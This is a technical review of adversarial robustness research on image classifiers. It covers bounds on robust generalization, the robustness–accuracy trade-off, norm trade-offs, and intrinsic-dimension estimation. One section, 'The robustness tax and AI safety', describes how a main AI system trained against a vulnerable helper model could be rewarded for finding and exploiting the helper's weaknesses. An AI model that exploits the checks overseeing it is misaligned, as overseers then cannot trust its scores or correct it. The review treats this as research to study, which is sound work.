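More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, established a partial connection for models that predict a number and measure error by its square. Suppose the labels contain random noise with variance σ², and a model with Lipschitz constant L has an average squared error of R on its unaltered training data. An attack of size ε changes a prediction by at most L·ε, so the robust training error is at most (√R + L·ε)². On new data, no model can have an average error below σ². The robust generalization gap is therefore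 at least

σ² − ( √R + L·ε )²

For example, if σ² = 0.25, R = 0.04 and L·ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A smooth model that fits the noise in its training labels must have such a gap. More and colleagues then show that smooth functions are too simple a class to fit that much noise in a large dataset. This gives a lower bound on L that grows as n^(1/d), where n is the number of examples.

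For n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is only 1.004, so this growth has almost no effect at the size of CIFAR-10. A more detailed version of the bound, for functions with small robust error, also depends on ε. Neither version involves the number of parameters, which enters only with further assumptions about the data. If the labels have no noise, σ² is zero and the formula for the gap gives no guarantee. The work links smoothness to robust generalization in one setting but does not show that larger networks would have higher robust accuracy on photographs.

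### When only a few directions matter

The lower bounds above come from problems in which the robust rule is complicated. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, study problems in which the rule is simple. Each input has d coordinates, and the learner predicts a number that depends on the input only through its position along m directions, with m much smaller than d. This m is different from the intrinsic dimension, because the inputs may vary in all d directions.

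They prove that for ℓ2 attacks and squared error, the best robust predictor can ignore every input direction that is irrelevant to the answer. The proof starts with any predictor and averages its output over the irrelevant directions. Attacks along those directions don't affect the averaged predictor. Under attacks along the relevant directions, averaging removes variation unrelated to the answer, so the robust error cannot increase. The proof requires the irrelevant part of the input to be statistically independent of both the relevant part and the answer.

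This allows training in two stages. Ordinary training of a network's first layer finds the relevant directions, and robust training then fits the last layer to use them. The number of examples needed for the second stage does not depend on d. It can grow exponentially with m, though not if the learner only has to match the best polynomial of a fixed degree.

The guarantee for the second stage assumes an oracle that has already found the directions accurately enough. Finding them requires more data as d grows. For Gaussian inputs and polynomial functions, known methods need a number of examples roughly proportional to d for a single direction and, under an extra condition, to d² for several. An ordinary learner that relies on these directions also has to find them, so robustness adds no further dependence on d. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, by contrast, the attacks were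 in the ℓ∞ norm and ordinary learning needed only one example, so a gap that grew with d could appear.

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also compared the two-stage method with adversarial training of the whole network from a random start. Their inputs had 100 dimensions and a single relevant direction, and every training step used new examples. Starting from the directions found by ordinary training gave a considerably lower robust test error, so in this small experiment adversarial training of the whole network used data less efficiently than the two-stage method.

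The independence condition is hard to reconcile with photographs. Prach and Lampert's experiments on CIFAR-10 showed that even the directions in which images vary little carry information about the class, so those directions could not be the irrelevant part that the theorem requires.

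## The price in ordinary accuracy, 2018 to 2026

Ordinary classifiers gain accuracy from weak patterns that an attacker can easily erase or reverse. A robust classifier cannot rely on those patterns, so it may label unaltered pictures less accurately. PGD training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. Later networks have narrowed this gap, but researchers disagree about whether it can close.

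### The cost in leading networks

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the first adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy above 95.5% and a robust accuracy above 74.5%. The network is a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. *VanillaBench*, which compares 186 robust networks with ordinary ones, lists a slightly more robust network that uses *MeanSparse* (2024). This method modifies a network after adversarial training so that it ignores small variations of its internal signals around their averages. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results for leading designs on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

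| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer (ViT-L/2) | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6 | 75.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best ordinary network in VanillaBench | 99.5 | not given |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | Best ordinary network in VanillaBench | 91.0 | not given |

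The robust accuracy figures are for attacks by AutoAttack. Even the vision transformer mislabels 4.24% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, more than eight times as many as the best ordinary network. On ImageNet, Swin-L makes more than twice as many errors as the best ordinary network.

Adversarial training causes only part of this difference, because the best ordinary networks also have different designs. VanillaBench compares each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and the robust networks are less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is more reliable because an ordinary result was available for the exact design of all 30 robust networks. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports a similar drop of about 10 points on ImageNet when the same three networks are trained with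 and without adversarial training.

The loss in ordinary accuracy also depends on the task and the attack. On CIFAR-10, it averages only 3.5 points for the weaker ℓ2 limit of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, it averages 17.5 points at 8/255.

Comparing networks of the same design can still understate how much ordinary accuracy adversarial training loses if their training data differ. Wu and colleagues trained mostly on pictures from an image generator. Their accuracy of 95.76% is slightly higher than the 95.2% of the ordinary network from 2017, but an ordinary vision transformer trained on the same pictures might do better.

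The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the robust networks published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, about 25 points below the best ordinary network of the time. For those published in 2024, the average was 77.4%, and the gap had shrunk to about 14 points.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data on which a classifier cannot be robust without losing ordinary accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

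Suppose d = 3,072 and η = 3/√d, or about 0.054. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 52% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with ε = 2η, about 0.108 in the ℓ∞ norm, can shift every weak feature by 2η towards the wrong class. The average of the weak features then has mean −ηy instead of ηy, and its sign matches the label only 0.13% of the time. The attacker cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1.

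| Classifier | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87 | 0.13 |
| Strong feature alone | 95 | 95 |
| Combination with the highest clean accuracy | 99.95 | below 1 |

No other classifier can have both a clean accuracy close to 100% and a high robust accuracy. For class +1, the proof runs as follows:

1. The attacker lowers the weak features of every example of class +1 by 2η. They then have the same distribution as the weak features of unaltered examples of class −1.
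2. Only the strong feature still separates the two groups. It is +1 in 95% of the attacked examples and in 5% of the unaltered examples of class −1.
3. Suppose the classifier answers +1 for a share s of the inputs with such weak features and a strong feature of +1. It is then right on 0.95s of the attacked examples and wrong on 0.05s of the unaltered ones, a ratio of 19 to 1.
4. If the strong feature is −1, the ratio is only 1 to 19, so answering +1 there gains less robust accuracy for each clean error.

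The same reasoning works with the classes swapped, so robust accuracy is at most 19 times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. These limits hold even for a classifier designed with complete knowledge of the data, so more training examples cannot remove them.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers trained on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels that were weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored them. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the more informative pixels. Adding the weakly related pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

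One objection to the artificial example is that its attack changes the correct label. If an input of class +1 has a strong feature of +1 and typical weak features, the attack gives it values that, in unaltered data, would be about 3.5 million times more likely to belong to class −1 than to class +1. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that, in a version with one weak feature, the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples as the paper defines them. Attacks on photographs are meant to leave the correct label unchanged, so the artificial example may not describe them well.

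### TRADES and the exchange rate

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. (They are a different group from the one that studied blind spots.) They start by splitting robust error into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attack to succeed. The network of Mądry and colleagues has 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy, so its clean error is 12.70% and its boundary error is 40.26%. Most of its failures under attack are therefore on pictures that it labels correctly when they are unaltered.

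TRADES uses a separate term for each part:

minimise over θ: E [ loss(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x′), f(x)) ]

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the network assigns to the classes. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the attacked and original pictures, whether or not the original answer was right. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. PGD training uses a single term that compares the output on the attacked picture with the true label.

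The table shows how ordinary and robust accuracy change with β on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. Wu and colleagues used AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, which is almost the same size.

| Network | β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| | 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| | 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |
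| WideResNet-34-10, Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 88.6 | 49.1 |
| | 6 | 84.9 | 56.6 |
| ViT-B/2, Wu and colleagues | 2 | 95.2 | 71.2 |
| | 6 | 93.1 | 70.7 |

For the ResNet-18, raising β, the weight on robustness, from 0.1 to 1 gained about four points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, but raising it from 1 to 5 gained only about one. For the vision transformer, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered both clean and robust accuracy. The trade-off between the two therefore depends on the network and its training data as well as on β.

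Changing how often a network trains on unaltered pictures has a similar effect, though not consistently. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the weight on unaltered pictures raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% and lowered its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. For a ResNet-18, the same change raised clean and robust accuracy by 0.7 and 1.4 points, respectively.

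### Is the cost in the data or in the sample?

Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may come from the data and persist however many pictures a network trains on. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute it to a shortage of training data. They point out that researchers choose changes too small for people to notice, so people already classify images both accurately and robustly. Yang and colleagues, who found that real image classes are well separated, likewise call the trade-off "not intrinsic". On the comparison with people, Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use patterns that people ignore.

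Raghunathan and colleagues use a small example to show how correct extra data can make predictions worse. A learner has to find three weights, whose true values are (1, 0, 1). Its only training example has features (0, 0, 1) and the correct output, 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learner picks the smallest, (0, 0, 1).

Suppose we now add an example with features (1, 1, 0) and the correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second, which was exactly right, is now wrong by 0.5. If the features are independent with mean zero, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. With a third example that determines the remaining weight, the learner would recover the true weights and the harm would disappear.

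In adversarial training, the attacked pictures act as extra examples. Their labels are correct, but they can lead a flexible model to learn a worse rule for other inputs. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates this by fitting a curve to a staircase. With few training points, an ordinary fit is nearly a straight line and has a small error everywhere. A robust fit, which must also be flat around each training point, swings away from the staircase between those points. With training points on every step, the robust fit would be better.

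On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced clean accuracy by less as the number of training images grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, with adversarial training sometimes improving clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but falling behind ordinary training when there were more.

Both trends could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Min and colleagues of a simple model with weak attacks, in which the drop in ordinary accuracy first grows as data is added, then shrinks to zero. With attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, the drop remains even with unlimited data. Neither CIFAR-10 experiment used enough pictures to show how large the drop would eventually be.

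Raghunathan and colleagues also tested whether unlabelled pictures could reduce the loss of clean accuracy. They used robust self-training, which three other groups had introduced in 2019. The method trains an ordinary network on the labelled pictures, uses it to label the others, and then trains a robust network on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never gives a larger clean error than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 they added 500,000 unlabelled pictures and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

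| Training method | Labelled pictures only | With 500,000 unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 0.3 |
| PGD | 87.3 / 45.8 | 91.8 / 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 / 55.4 | 89.7 / 63.1 |

The extra pictures improved both accuracies for both robust methods. They also helped ordinary training, so each robust method should be compared with ordinary training in the same column. The gap in ordinary accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for PGD training, and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. This is good evidence that a shortage of data causes a large part of the gap. It does not show whether the rest would disappear with still more pictures, or with human labels in place of the network's own, which contain mistakes.

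The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of attack. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to resist small rotations and shifts of the image, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without extra data.

### How far the decision boundary has to move

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, remove the shortage of data from the problem altogether. They consider two classes whose distributions are fully known and place no restriction on the form of the classifier. They then ask how far the boundary of the most robust classifier can be from the boundary with the lowest clean error. Within any bounded region, for small ε:

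- the distance is at most C·√ε if the clean boundary may have corners;
- the distance is at most C′·ε if the clean boundary is regular, which for ℓ2 attacks means smooth with limited curvature.

The constants C and C′ depend on the data but not on ε. Both rates are the best possible.

A rough calculation in the plane shows why robustness moves a classifier's boundary by about √ε at a corner but only about ε along a smooth curve. For small ε, the boundary error is about ε times the length of the boundary, so a shorter boundary can lower the total error even if it adds a few clean errors. Cutting off a corner at distance t shortens the boundary by about t, which reduces the boundary error by about εt. The piece cut off has an area of about t², and the densities of the two classes differ there by about t, so the cut adds about t³ to the clean error. The total error falls as long as t³ is less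 than εt, so the cut can reach t = √ε. Moving a smooth curve inwards by t also reduces the boundary error by about εt, but it adds about t² to the clean error, so the total falls only while t is less than about ε.

These bounds on distance also limit the loss in clean accuracy. The two classes are almost equally likely near the clean boundary, so moving it by t raises the clean error by only about t². The loss is therefore at most of order ε in general and ε² for regular boundaries, which is small for weak attacks.

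The new bounds are compatible with the example of Tsipras and colleagues because the bounds apply to fixed data as ε shrinks. In the example, ε is large enough to move the weak features of one class exactly onto those of the other. Morris and colleagues describe the example as a conflict for linear classifiers, but its 19-to-1 limit applies to every classifier.

The bounds are hard to apply to photographs. They assume that the data fill the whole d-dimensional space, whereas natural images probably lie near a lower-dimensional surface. Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, but it assumes on the order of ε^(−a·d) examples, with a between 1.5 and 3. For d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 examples, though the proof does not show that this many are necessary.

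### Robustness in one norm and in another

Making a classifier more robust to one kind of attack can also make it less robust to another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with two classes that lie on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 3, the boundary halfway between the classes in the ℓ2 norm is a sphere of radius 2, at distance 1 from both.

In the ℓ∞ norm, a ball is a cube, and the halfway boundary is different. Place a cube on top of the inner sphere so that its lower face touches the highest point, and enlarge it until its upper corners reach the outer sphere. The centre of the cube is then equally far from both spheres in the ℓ∞ norm, so it lies on the halfway boundary. If half the side of the cube is Δ, each upper corner has d − 1 coordinates of size Δ and one of 1 + 2Δ. The corner lies on the outer sphere, so

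(d − 1)Δ² + (1 + 2Δ)² = 9

In two dimensions, Δ is 0.93. In 3,072 dimensions it is only 0.05, because a cube's corners are far from its centre in high dimensions. An ℓ2 attack of size 0.05 straight up from the top of the inner sphere therefore reaches the ℓ∞ boundary. An ℓ2 attack would need a size of at least 1 to reach the ℓ2 boundary.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell conclude that no single boundary can be optimally robust in every norm. Their example does not prove this under their own definition of robustness, which is the size of the smallest change that succeeds anywhere. The two spheres in the example are 2/√d apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so no boundary can resist ℓ∞ attacks larger than 1/√d everywhere. The sphere of radius 2 reaches this limit and is also the best boundary in the ℓ2 norm. The example does show that a learner aiming for the ℓ∞ halfway boundary can needlessly lose nearly all of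 its ℓ2 robustness.

A trained network's robustness can differ greatly between norms. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite tests by Schott and colleagues (2018) on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Its accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks and to 0% under attacks that change only a few pixels but by any amount. Schott and colleagues' own defence kept 80% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks but only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks.

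### The "robustness tax" and AI safety

Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this loss of accuracy matters well beyond image classification. Many plans for making advanced AI systems safe use a helper AI system to train the main system or check its behaviour. For example, the helper might score the main system's answers, and training would then push the main system towards high scores. If the helper has exploitable weaknesses, this training rewards the main system for finding them.

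A robust helper would solve this problem, but Gleave and colleagues expect it to be less capable, a loss they call a "robustness tax". If the tax is large, the most capable systems at any given time are likely to be vulnerable, and developers will be tempted to use them anyway. Gleave and colleagues do not expect greater capability alone to solve the problem. Their attack on KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, won 97% of its games.

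Their figures for the loss in ordinary accuracy came from ImageNet. DiffPure, a leading defence that uses an image generator to clean up each picture before classifying it, had a clean accuracy of 74% and a robust accuracy of 43% at 4/255. The best ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 91.0%. Another defence reached a clean accuracy of 84%, which ordinary networks had achieved four years earlier.

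Later results show a smaller loss of clean accuracy. At the same ε, the Swin-L network in the comparison by Reznik and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 79.7% and a robust accuracy of 62.3%. Its clean accuracy is about 11 points below that of the best ordinary network, whereas DiffPure's was 17 points below. Robust accuracy rose by 19 points, so both kinds of accuracy improved together. The prediction that robust systems would lag behind has held up on ImageNet, since 79.7% is still lower than the 84% that ordinary networks had reached by 2018. None of these figures measures the loss for a helper that scores text or actions.

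A network that loses little ordinary accuracy at ε = 4/255 might still make a poor helper, because a main system could search for inputs far outside the ε-ball. Reznik and colleagues did such a search, using an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two robust ImageNet networks would favour different classes. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes. On the pictures designed with a given network, that network agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. Individual people agreed with the majority of the other participants at least 85% of the time.

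## Measuring the intrinsic dimension of images, 2004 to 2026

The intrinsic dimension k is an exponent in the covering argument, so an error of a few units in k changes the predicted amount of data by orders of magnitude. Researchers estimate k from the distances between images in a dataset or, more recently, from networks that remove noise from images. Published estimates for MNIST's handwritten digits range from 7 to 152.

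### Counting neighbours

On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, doubling the radius of a circle multiplies the number of points inside by about 4. On a line the factor is 2, and in k dimensions it is 2^k. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) uses this growth rate to estimate the dimension of a dataset.

Let r₁, r₂, …, r_m be the distances from one image to its m nearest neighbours, in increasing order. The method assumes that the density of images is roughly constant in this small region.

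1. The m − 1 closer neighbours then lie at random in a k-dimensional ball of radius r_m. Each is within distance t of the centre with probability (t/r_m)^k, the share of the ball's volume within t.
2. The logarithm ln(r_m/r) for such a neighbour therefore exceeds any value u with probability e^(−ku).
3. A quantity with this distribution has an average of 1/k.
4. The average of the m − 1 logarithms estimates 1/k, so its inverse estimates k:

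estimate of k = (m − 1) / [ ln(r_m/r₁) + ln(r_m/r₂) + … + ln(r_m/r_{m−1}) ]

Suppose an image has five neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7 and 2.0. Dividing 2.0 by each of the other four distances and taking logarithms gives 0.69, 0.51, 0.29 and 0.16. These add up to 1.65, so the estimate is 4/1.65, or 2.4. Inverting an average of so few random numbers tends to give too high a result. Levina and Bickel note that replacing m − 1 with m − 2 corrects this, and the estimate becomes 3/1.65, or 1.8.

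The estimate from a single image is very noisy. With 20 neighbours and a true intrinsic dimension k of 20, the standard deviation is about 4.9, so researchers combine the results from many images. Levina and Bickel average the estimates, while Pope and colleagues average the logarithms and then invert once, which avoids most of the upward error.

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses only each image's two nearest neighbours, so the density has to be constant only as far as the second neighbour. The ratio of their distances, r₂/r₁, exceeds x with probability x^(−k), where k is the intrinsic dimension. The method sorts the ratios from all the images and fits a straight line whose slope is k. The software paper *intRinsic* (2021) describes a variant that uses maximum likelihood instead, as Levina and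 Bickel do.

Half of all images should have a ratio above 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2 but 1.035 for k = 20 and 1.016 for k = 45. In high dimensions, the method therefore depends on very small differences. A few outliers can also distort the fit. On 2,500 points from a 20-dimensional distribution with many extreme values, Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 6. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised it to 22.

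### Linear spread

The participation ratio is another common measure of dimension, but it measures how many flat directions the data spread over. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the data along their principal directions, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variation. Then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

If the data vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

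A curved set can have a large participation ratio and a small k. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, use a curve whose 100 coordinates are sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t. The number t fixes every point, so k is 1. Over a full period the coordinates have equal variances and no correlation, so the participation ratio is 100. They estimated the curve's dimension as 98 with a related linear method and 1.0 with nearest neighbours.

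The participation ratio can also underestimate k. A cloud with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 99 others has k = 100 but a participation ratio of only 3.9. The participation ratio is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on k, and it cannot replace k in a covering count.

### The estimates of 2021

Pope and colleagues applied the nearest-neighbour formula to standard image collections, using between 3 and 20 neighbours.

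| Neighbours (m) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 | 38 |
| 10 | 12 | 25 | 43 |
| 20 | 13 | 26 | 43 |
| Pixel values per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |

To check the method on realistic images of known dimension, they used BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture, and fixed most of the numbers at zero. The pictures cannot have more dimensions than there are free numbers, because none of the generator's operations can add a dimension. With ten free numbers, the estimates for pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog, settled around 10.

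The results were less reassuring with more free numbers. These are the estimates from 10,000 basenji pictures:

| Free numbers | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.1 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 15.7 | 19.0 |
| 32 | 16.0 | 23.5 | 27.9 |
| 64 | 20.0 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| 128 | 20.0 | 28.5 | 31.3 |

Doubling the free numbers from 64 to 128 left the estimates unchanged. The generator may make little use of the extra numbers, since their count is only an upper limit on k, or the method may be unable to detect them. The check therefore supports estimates around 10 or 20 but provides little evidence about higher ones. At each m, the estimate for CIFAR-10 falls between those for 16 and 32 free numbers. This is some evidence that its dimension is in that range, provided that the method errs in the same way on photographs and generated dogs.

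Pope and colleagues also tested how k affects the data needed for ordinary learning. They generated pictures of basenjis and beagles from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers, shrank them all to 32 × 32 pixels, and trained networks to tell the two breeds apart. With more free numbers, the networks needed more training examples to reach the same test error. When Pope and colleagues kept 128 free numbers and varied the picture size from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels, the number of examples needed hardly changed.

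Pairs of classes from real datasets mostly followed the same order, with MNIST needing the fewest examples and ImageNet the most. But some curves crossed when training sets were small, and SVHN, the house-number dataset, was closer to CIFAR-10 than its estimated dimension suggested. The experiments are good evidence that k affects learning and that the number of pixels matters little. However, they did not include adversarial attacks. They also do not establish that the data requirement rises exponentially with k, only that it rises.

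### Why nearest-neighbour estimates fall short

For n evenly scattered points in k dimensions, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as n^(−1/k). Halving that distance takes 2^k times as many images, which is about 35 trillion times as many for k = 45. In a practical dataset, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore far away when k is large. The sheet the images lie on may bend over that distance and the data may thin out, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly with distance than the formula assumes, and the estimate of k comes out too low.

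Levina and Bickel saw this in their own simulations and described it as a problem shared by all dimension estimators. They expected it to matter little in practice, because most interesting data would have a low dimension. It matters a great deal for the covering argument, because a reliable estimate of a high k requires closely packed images, which datasets lack according to the argument.

Stanczuk and colleagues measured the shortfall on artificial images of squares and blurry spots with a known number of adjustable features. For a true dimension of 10, the nearest-neighbour estimates were between 8 and 9. For 20 they were 14 to 16, and for 100 they were 34 to 40. In *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour estimates were off by about 80 on a curved 128-dimensional set with 2,000 points.

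An experiment by Pope and colleagues shows an even larger error. They added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The noise varied independently in 2,560 directions, so the true dimension was at least 2,560, but the estimates were between 136 and 197.

Different methods also disagree on the same unaltered images. The table includes GeoMLE, a nearest-neighbour method that tries to correct for curvature and uneven density, and local PCA, which counts the directions in which an image's neighbours vary noticeably. The graph method measures distance by adding up short steps between neighbouring images.

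| Method | Source | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, m = 5 | Pope and colleagues | 11 | 21 |
| Nearest neighbours, m = 5 | Haldar and colleagues | 13.4 | 27.7 |
| Two nearest neighbours | Pope and colleagues | 15 | 11 |
| Two nearest neighbours | Haldar and colleagues | 14.9 | 31.7 |
| GeoMLE | Pope and colleagues | 25 | 96 |
| Graph distances | Pope and colleagues | 7 | 7 |
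| Local PCA | Haldar and colleagues | 38 | 9 |

Only some of the methods give photographs a higher dimension than digits. Two groups using the two-nearest-neighbour method on CIFAR-10 got 11 and 31.7, so implementation details must matter too. The averaging step may explain the smaller difference between 21 and 27.7. With five neighbours, averaging the estimates instead of the logarithms inflates the result by about a third, which would turn 21 into 28.

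### Scale, noise and separate pieces

The dimension of a dataset can depend on how closely one looks. *DADApy* (2022), a paper on another software package, gives the example of a spiral, which is a line up close but fills a two-dimensional disc when seen from farther away. Noise has the opposite effect, so a slightly noisy line looks one-dimensional from a distance but has more dimensions up close.

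Estimators measure dimension at a smaller scale when there are more images, because neighbours are closer together in a larger sample. Facco and colleagues scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. Samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct dimension, 2, but the estimate rose with more points because the method began to detect the noise. They therefore recommend estimating the dimension for subsets of many sizes and looking for a range over which it stays constant. For MNIST's handwritten 2s, they found such a plateau at 13.4, with between 300 and 500 images.

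The relevant scale for the covering argument is the radius δ of the balls. If camera noise changes each pixel value by at most one brightness level, covering the noisy images in the ℓ∞ norm takes no more balls than covering the clean ones with a radius one level smaller. The noise may add thousands of dimensions at the finest scale, but it barely changes the number of balls when δ is 19 or 38 levels. An estimator that measures dimension at scales much finer than δ can therefore be correct at those scales and still give the wrong k for the covering argument.

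The support may also consist of separate pieces with different dimensions. Haldar and colleagues estimated the dimension of each CIFAR-10 class separately and got 18.3 for airplanes and 24.4 for trucks with the same method. When dimensions differ, their average understates the number of balls needed to cover the support. For example, if half of all images lie on a 10-dimensional piece and half on a 30-dimensional one, the pieces need about 10^10 and 10^30 balls at ten balls per axis. The total is about 10^30, but the average dimension of 20 suggests 10^20.

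### Estimates from diffusion models

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove random noise from images, which allows it to generate new images from pure noise. To do this well, it has to learn where the sheet of real images lies. Stanczuk and colleagues use this knowledge to measure k:

1. Take one image and make many slightly noisy copies, four times as many as the image has pixel values.
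2. Compute the direction in which the model would correct each copy. For small noise, the correction points almost straight back to the sheet.
3. Count the independent directions among the corrections. These are the d − k directions that lead off the sheet.
4. Subtract that count from d.

On the artificial images with 100 adjustable features, this method gave estimates of 100 for the squares and 98 for the spots. On MNIST, it gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, with the other digits in between. Each MNIST figure is the highest estimate from several images of that digit. Stanczuk and colleagues found that taking the highest estimate was most accurate in their tests. Their nearest-neighbour estimates for MNIST were 13 and 14.

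Stanczuk and colleagues supported the higher figures with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. The rebuilt digits were still improving steeply when the list had 13 numbers, and they kept improving until it had roughly 150. Stanczuk and colleagues concluded that the estimates by Pope and colleagues need careful interpretation. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) goes further and says the nearest-neighbour method severely underestimates the dimension.

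In *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) use a faster method. Adding noise of size σ to a k-dimensional sheet in d-dimensional space spreads its probability over the d − k directions off the sheet, so the density at a point on the sheet is proportional to σ^(−(d − k)). How fast the density falls as σ grows gives k, and a single diffusion model is enough to estimate this rate. Their estimates averaged about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

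The simple network that Kamkari and colleagues used for digits could not generate good colour images, and with a better design their procedure for choosing σ no longer gave sensible dimensions. On CIFAR-10 they used the method to rank images instead. Images with higher scores had more detail and compressed to larger files. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend strongly on the network's design. For CIFAR-10, their work therefore measures relative complexity but does not give a dependable value of k.

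Yeats and colleagues show how easily noise in the data can inflate such estimates. They add noise to an image and measure how well a model can recover it. Noise that leads off the sheet is recognisable, but noise along the sheet just produces another plausible image. With the noise scaled to variance 1 in every direction, the expected squared error is therefore about 1 for each direction along the sheet and 0 for each direction off it, which adds up to k. If the sheet has a slight thickness s, the total is at least

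k + (d − k) · s² / (σ² + s²)

For CIFAR-10, with k = 26 and a thickness one tenth of the added noise, the second term is about 30, which raises the estimate from 26 to about 56. Imperfect models raise it further. Nearest-neighbour estimates for images are probably too low, but diffusion-based estimates may also be wrong, particularly at the scale that matters for covering.

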